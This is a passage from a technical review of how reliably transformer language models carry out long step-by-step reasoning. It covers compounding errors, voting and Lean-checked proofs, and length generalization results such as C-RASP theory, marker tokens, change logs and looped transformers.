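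Bai and colleagues then trained a network without written working but with the extra task of predicting each column's total, including the carry, and it reached 99% accuracy. Like the hints in Li and colleagues' experiments, the extra task supplies intermediate results as targets. It is specific to multiplication, so it isn't a general fix. Scale or other training data may also raise accuracy considerably, since Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%.

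*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to writing the problem as a single line of digits. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step depends only on nearby cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough to solve the problem. Both accounts attribute the difficulty to the solution that training finds when the problem is presented in a particular way.

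### The compounding-error argument

The second conclusion of *Faith and Fate* is about models that have learned the steps but sometimes make mistakes in carrying them out. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. The probability that it gets all n steps right is then (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and under 1% for 500.

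Dziri and colleagues also allow for some recovery. Let s be the probability that the current value is right, and let c be the highest chance that a step turns a wrong value into a right one. After the next step, the value is right with probability at most

(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s).

The first term is the chance of staying right, and the second is the chance of recovering. Over many steps, this bound settles at the value of s that the formula leaves unchanged, which is c/(c + ε). With ε = 1%, the ceiling is 90% if c = 9%, 50% if c = 1% and only 9% if c = 0.1%. (The paper's informal propositions describe the probability of error as decreasing with n, but the formulas show that it rises.)

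The pessimistic conclusion holds only if c is much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that a step applied to a wrong value gives the right result only by luck, which is rare if there are many possible results. But a model can also recover by rereading its work, noticing the mistake and redoing the step. The propositions also apply to any imperfect solver, including a person with pencil and paper, so they don't show a weakness specific to transformers. How much they matter depends on the sizes of ε and c, and on whether ε stays the same as the chain grows.

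*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token has the same error rate. In its model, mistakes are much more likely at a few key tokens, and the rest are nearly certain to be right. If a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others are always right, the whole text has a 37% chance of being correct. If every token had a 1% error rate, it would have practically no chance. This model may well describe ordinary prose. But in tracking cups or adding up a list, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the probability of success still falls exponentially.

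### Error rates in a single chain

The simple formula comes close to describing errors in long addition. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. All became less accurate as the numbers got longer, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Many mistakes came from shifting one number relative to the other. Others came from columns that add up to 9 or 10, where a difference of one decides whether to carry. These make up about a fifth of all columns. For some models, the number of these columns they got through before their first carrying mistake was close to what independent errors at a fixed rate would produce.

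Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how error rates change during a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total of the numbers, so the models didn't have to plan anything. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th word.

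The error rate rose during a run, partly because a model's earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. To show this, Sinha and colleagues replaced some of the earlier totals with wrong ones. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the 100th word, and this was true of larger models too. For these models, a formula with a fixed ε therefore overestimates accuracy. Wrong totals in the history did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before they answer, even when every earlier total was wrong.

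Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, a model with 670 billion parameters, couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, the limits were much higher:

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
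| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If errors were independent and never corrected, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. Under the same assumptions, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps if ε = 1%, 693 if ε = 0.1% and 6,931 if ε = 0.01%. Improving accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete runs ten times longer with the same chance of success. However, Sinha and colleagues note that this task is parallelizable. A model can add the numbers in groups, so 2,176 additions are easier than 2,176 steps that each depend on the previous result.

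Models also recover from mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserts errors into models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Every model sometimes corrected the errors, but all except DeepSeek-R1 became noticeably less accurate. A realistic c is therefore well above the chance level in the 2023 argument, but for most of these models it was not high enough to fully offset the inserted errors.

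Models have become much better at multiplication since GPT-4's 59%. Sato found that GPT-5.2, when told to give only the answer, got every product up to 126 × 126 right. Its first mistake was 127 × 82, where it answered 10314 instead of 10414. It also got the parity of the five-bit string 11000 wrong. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) reports informal tests on seven products of up to nine digits by nine digits. In a June 2026 update with five attempts at each product, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. But sanand0 doesn't state whether the models could use a calculator, so these scores may not measure unaided multiplication.

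### Votes, tools and proof checkers

A model doesn't have to do a long task in one chain. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. According to earlier work they cite, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, and then their success rate fell to zero. Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

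Each move was a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small model. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same alternative, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with probability

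1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With a per-step accuracy of p = 99.9% and a required lead of k = 3 votes, voting picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so a million-step run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. A single chain with the same p and no way to recover from errors would succeed with probability around 10^−435. The lead needed to maintain a given overall reliability grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

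Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting gave only marginal gains, but they let models complete a whole list before the vote. The chance that a chain is entirely correct falls exponentially with its length, so longer lists require more chains before even a few agree on the right answer. Voting after every step avoids this. Isolating the steps also seems to help in itself. In the comparisons in *LEAD* (2026), it improved reliability more than shortening the text the model had to read.

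Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it can't correct a mistake that most calls make. One of the million steps took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and the division into steps, so their experiment is evidence that models can reliably execute a known method, but little evidence that they can find one. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a less repetitive case, in which a model computes MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file, through a 196-step run of dependent tool calls. This approach also relies on voting to make the arithmetic reliable.

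A proof checker can catch a mistake even when every attempt makes it. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Lean accepted the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten more results on long-standing open problems. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the proofs have Lean versions and that each cost less than $2,000 to find.

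These proofs show that systems built on language models can carry out long, exact reasoning despite compounding errors. They don't show that a single chain is reliable. If a chain succeeds only 1% of the time, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one success, which a checker can then pick out. Failed attempts cost money but don't affect the final proof. For example, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis after an initial run had failed. The successful effort used 31 million output tokens and about 60 subagents. If each token had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, and nothing could correct or discard that error, the effort would have had about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of success.

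The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 is closer to a test of one model working alone. The conjecture concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says a general-purpose reasoning model produced the disproof without extra software to guide it through proof strategies, and outside mathematicians checked the result. The disproof shows that such a model can get a long argument right at least once. It is harder to tell from published successes how often this happens. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't reveal how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

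## Reasoning over longer problems than those seen in training

Length generalization means correctly solving problems longer than any seen in training. It is a stricter test than expressivity. A proof that a transformer can express a task only has to show that some weights work at every length. Training has to find such weights from examples of bounded length, and many procedures that agree on all of those examples disagree on longer ones. If no training string has more than 50 bits, for instance, training doesn't penalise a procedure that ignores the 51st. Chain of thought doesn't remove this difficulty, because a longer problem usually needs a longer chain than any in the training data. For example, GPT-3 failed on larger multiplications even after fine-tuning on written solutions.

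### Early findings

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned four of Google's LaMDA language models, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, on the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits. Model size had little effect on accuracy on longer strings. On a second task, following chains of variable assignments, the models were almost perfect at the training lengths, but accuracy fell quickly beyond them. Fine-tuning on written intermediate steps, which early work called scratchpads, led to similar failures.

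One suspected cause of failure on longer problems was the position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared four common encodings with no encoding, and the networks without one generalised best. A decoder can still represent the order of tokens without an encoding because each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. Scratchpads helped only on some tasks, and their format made a large difference.

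In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Guided by this conjecture, they got transformers trained from scratch to generalise strongly to longer inputs on parity and addition for the first time. But nobody had fully formalised RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

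### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. Their version uses C-RASP, a small language based on counting. A C-RASP program computes a series of values at each position in the text, each of which is a whole number or a true/false value. It can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions where some condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with AND and NOT. To decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s, a program counts both and compares the totals at the last position. An extended version can also look a fixed distance back, for example at the previous token, and use repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

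Some simple tasks have no C-RASP program, even in the extended version. Parity is one of them, because comparing counts doesn't reveal whether a count is odd. Another is finding the latest value of something that changes. In a string of the letters a, b and e, where e means "no change", a program can count the a's and b's, but it can't always tell which came last.

For each length n, the idealised learner considers transformers that can read up to n tokens, give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and carry out the same computation wherever in their context the input begins. It picks one that is as simple as possible, or very nearly so. The measure of complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are.

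Huang and colleagues prove that if a task has a C-RASP program, then for all sufficiently large n, a learner trained on inputs of up to n/2 tokens picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The factor of two is arbitrary. The existence of a program limits the complexity of the transformers that the learner picks. Only finitely many procedures fall within this limit, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once the training data include all those lengths, only correct procedures remain.

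The theorem gives no bound on how long the training examples must be. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), later work showed that no general method can compute such a bound for C-RASP, although bounds exist for a version with limited precision. Real training also uses only a sample of the possible inputs and doesn't search for the simplest network that fits them.

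Despite these idealisations, the theory predicted experiments well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They counted an output as correct only if every token was right. The networks generalised on the 13 languages for which the team had found C-RASP programs and failed on the four for which it had proved that no such program exists. They could also copy strings without repeated tokens but not strings with them, as the theory predicted. All of these tasks are in TC0, so the limits on a single pass couldn't have predicted which ones the networks would fail on.

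### Parity with a chain of thought

Parity has no C-RASP program for a single pass, but it does have one that writes a chain of thought. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, give the following procedure:

1. Write "even".
2. As long as the number of words written is no greater than the number of 1s in the input, write the opposite of the last word.
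3. Then stop, and repeat the last word as the answer.

The input 1101 contains three 1s, so the chain has four words, "even, odd, even, odd", and the answer is odd. Each step needs only two counts and the previous word.

The more obvious chain gives the running parity after each bit, which for 1101 is "odd, even, even, odd". To write the third word, the model must find the third bit of the input. How far back that bit lies depends on the length of the string, so a rule learned on short strings may not work on longer ones. Kraus and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 30 bits with each kind of chain. The networks trained with the first kind still did well at 60 bits, but those trained with running parities failed.

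### The limit with a fixed vocabulary

Kraus and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is fixed and finite, every yes-or-no problem that a C-RASP program can solve with a chain of thought is in TC0, no matter how long the chain is. The theorem covers transformers with no position encoding or with a learned vector for each position. Kraus and colleagues expect it to hold for two other common types of position encoding, rotary encodings and ALiBi.

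The proof uses the same lookup trick as the TC0 bound for a single pass. A C-RASP program can use the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few tokens. For an input of N tokens, each count takes about log N bits, so there are only polynomially many combinations of counts. A threshold circuit can compute the counts and then look up the answer that the chain would reach.

Chain of thought therefore adds much less under this stricter requirement than it does to expressivity. For example, a transformer with suitable weights can track five cups through any number of swaps by writing out each arrangement. Most of that procedure also meets the stricter requirement, except for fetching the next swap from the list, which requires finding a token by its position.

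The result covers only what the idealised learner is guaranteed to achieve, and ordinary training may do better or worse. For a problem outside TC0, it implies that the learner keeps failing under at least one way of increasing the test length along with the training length. It does not establish failure at any particular longer length, so a network trained on lists of 30 swaps could still be perfect on lists of 60.

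### Markers and logs of changes

To get past the limit, Kraus and colleagues return to the simulation of a Turing machine and identify two steps that don't generalise to longer problems. The first is copying, which here includes referring back to an arbitrary cell of the tape. The model copies by finding the current token earlier in the text and writing whatever followed it, which goes wrong when the token appears several times. They therefore give each cell a unique marker token, so that the model can find a cell by matching markers.

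The second difficult step is finding the latest value of a cell that the machine has visited many times. The remedy is to record both the old and the new value at each change. The model can then compute a balance for each symbol by counting the times it entered the cell, including as the starting value, and subtracting the times it left. The current symbol always has a balance of 1 and every other symbol has 0, so the model doesn't have to work out which change came last. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. The symbol 0 was there at the start, entered once and left twice, so its balance is 0. The symbol 1 entered twice and left once, so its balance is 1 and the cell contains 1.

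With both remedies, a chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine in a way that the idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs. For a machine with one tape, the chain uses four tokens per move: the state, the marker of the current cell, a separator, and the change or a note that nothing changed. The vocabulary must grow with the problem because every cell needs a marker. For a real model with a context window of N tokens, about N/2 markers are enough. No single training example is long enough to use all of them, so the numbering starts at a random marker in each example.

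Kraus and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 result that gets around the limit with specially designed position encodings instead of a growing vocabulary. It achieves the same generality, though nobody had yet trained language models with those encodings.

### Do the remedies work in practice?

Kraus and colleagues trained networks with six layers and 25 million parameters on problems up to length 30 and tested them up to length 60. On nested logical formulas, markers clearly improved length generalization. On the five-object version of the cups problem, networks with markers generalized to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a log of changes improved this further. An analysis of a variant with only two kinds of object supports the explanation. Markers reduced copying mistakes, but wrong updates became the main type of error on longer lists, and logging the changes kept these errors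 rare.

For each format, Kraus and colleagues trained 21 networks and reported only the three that did best on a validation set, which included longer problems. When they trained on lists of up to 50 swaps, only one network with both remedies generalised. The markers also made the formula task easier by giving the order of evaluation and pointing from each operator to its inputs, so the network didn't have to work out the formula's structure from its parentheses.

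The same ideas helped three pretrained models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B, without further training. The prompts included five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as markers. The tests used 100 problems at each of five lengths from 10 to 30. Markers generally improved accuracy on both formulas and swaps, with larger gains on longer problems. Without markers, the models sometimes did worse than random guessing because they stopped following the instructions, so not all of the improvement came from better retrieval.

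In another test, the models read a short program and gave the final values of some variables without writing any steps. All three did much better when comments such as "node_b: 1 -> 0" recorded each change. Writing those comments requires tracking the values, but a program that produces training data could do this automatically. Kraus and colleagues suggest including such chains in the training of language models, but note that it is hard to say what a log of changes would look like for many real problems.

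### A wider test of the theories

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do in a single pass. They trained networks on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. For each task, they tried 27 configurations (three model sizes and nine position encodings), each with five random starts. A task counted as solved if at least one trained network scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where random guessing scores 0%.

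C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. TC0 correctly predicted 8, mainly because many of the tasks that the networks failed to learn are in TC0. But predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 10 of them.

Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions concerned brackets nested to a limited depth, where it predicted success but the networks failed. The third concerned a simple lookup task, in which the network finds an earlier copy of the current token and outputs the token after it. C-RASP predicted failure, but networks in 5 of the 27 configurations generalised. Altabaa and colleagues say this is because C-RASP only counts, whereas real attention can select tokens by their content. The version of C-RASP may also matter, since they used the basic one and Huang and colleagues had shown that the extended one can handle some forms of this task.

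Networks failed on parity, as C-RASP predicts, but perhaps for a different reason. Networks trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings reached only 50% to 59% accuracy on the training data, although only 256 such strings exist. Because they hadn't learned the short strings, their failure on longer ones doesn't test whether they can generalise. The choice of position encoding also mattered a great deal, and no option worked on every task. Using no encoding, which had done best in 2023, was the only option that generalised on brackets of one type with unlimited nesting, and only one of five networks succeeded.

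Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to pretrained models. Without reasoning, the models did well at every size only on tasks that amount to finding a single item in a list. With reasoning, GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, solved most of the tasks up to size 128, the largest they tried. Binary addition was one exception. The comparison shows how much a chain of thought can add in practice, but it doesn't measure length generalization, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long GPT-5's training problems were.

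### When written steps hurt

A chain of thought can also make length generalization worse. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a Lean proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned some pretrained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to write the proof and then the verdict, and others to give only the verdict. They trained the models only on statements with proofs no longer than the median, and tested them on those with longer proofs.

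The title refers to the shapes of the problem sets. Two were broad and shallow, like a round loaf, with many statements of each size and relatively short proofs. On these, the models that wrote proofs usually did better. The other two were narrow, and one of them was also much deeper than the rest. This deeper set consisted of variations on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Proofs of these statements can be exponentially long. On the narrow sets, the models that answered directly did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model on the pigeonhole problems.

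On deep statements, models failed mainly because they kept writing and never reached a verdict. When they reached one, they generally made fewer mistakes than the models that answered directly. Narrow sets may also offer shortcuts. In the other one, the model only had to check whether a given proposition appeared in a list, which requires little or no proof.

Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol comes before another in one of several separate chains. When they doubled the number of chains, accuracy at longer distances fell to about a quarter for networks that answered directly, but stayed the same for those that first listed the symbols in a chain. When they doubled the length of the chains, networks that answered directly had to be about twice as wide to keep learning the task, and those that wrote out the list had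 to be about four times as wide. The list makes the task harder to learn because it dilutes the one symbol that matters among many others.

In the main experiment, the models that wrote proofs had learned from fixed examples, which included dead ends from the proof search. Models that learn which steps to write through reinforcement learning, as many current reasoning models do, may learn to stop sooner or take a shorter route.

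### Reusing the same layers

Looped transformers can also do more steps on longer problems, without generating more text or adding weights. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) trained these networks on tasks including copying, parity and addition, using more loops for longer problems. The training data gave only the final answers, and the networks generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives the researchers tested. But this method requires knowing in advance how many loops a problem needs.

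Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, dropped that requirement. Their networks memorised facts about an invented world, then had to combine them in a single pass to answer questions like "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" An ordinary transformer may store the second fact in an early layer, which it can't return to after a later layer has identified the performer. A looped transformer can, because it runs the same layers again. When neither fact had been part of any combination in training, ordinary transformers failed completely, while a network with just two loops answered many questions correctly.

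Looped networks could also follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on, but only if they ran for more loops than in training. After training on chains of up to 12 facts, a network trained with six loops reached chains of 14, and one trained with eight reached 19. As the number of loops increased, the network's preference for the right answer rose to a peak and then declined, a problem known as overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller error could lead to a wrong answer.

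In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained both designs on inputs of up to 12 tokens and then examined their internals. Fan and colleagues' design kept its current result in one place and took the next relation from the list in each loop. Kohli and colleagues' design moved the result along the list from one position to the next. Both networks continued these procedures on inputs of 15 tokens, so they had learned something reusable. On much longer inputs, the internal signals that kept the procedures going weakened. The networks rarely corrected the resulting mistakes, which carried over into later steps, as they do in a written chain of thought. On some tasks, both designs also used shortcuts to reach right answers without computing every intermediate result.

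A transformer can generalize exactly to longer problems if its design supplies enough of the procedure. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a looped transformer with only 280 adjustable parameters that evaluates logical formulas. Its position encoding counts parentheses to find the innermost expressions. Each loop replaces those expressions with their values, and the network stops when a single value remains. They prove that a version with hand-set weights is correct on formulas of any length. Networks that started from random weights and trained only on formulas with one or two levels of nesting also learned to evaluate longer ones perfectly. However, the inputs must be fully parenthesised and the design fixes the order of evaluation, so the network has much less to learn than an ordinary transformer would.
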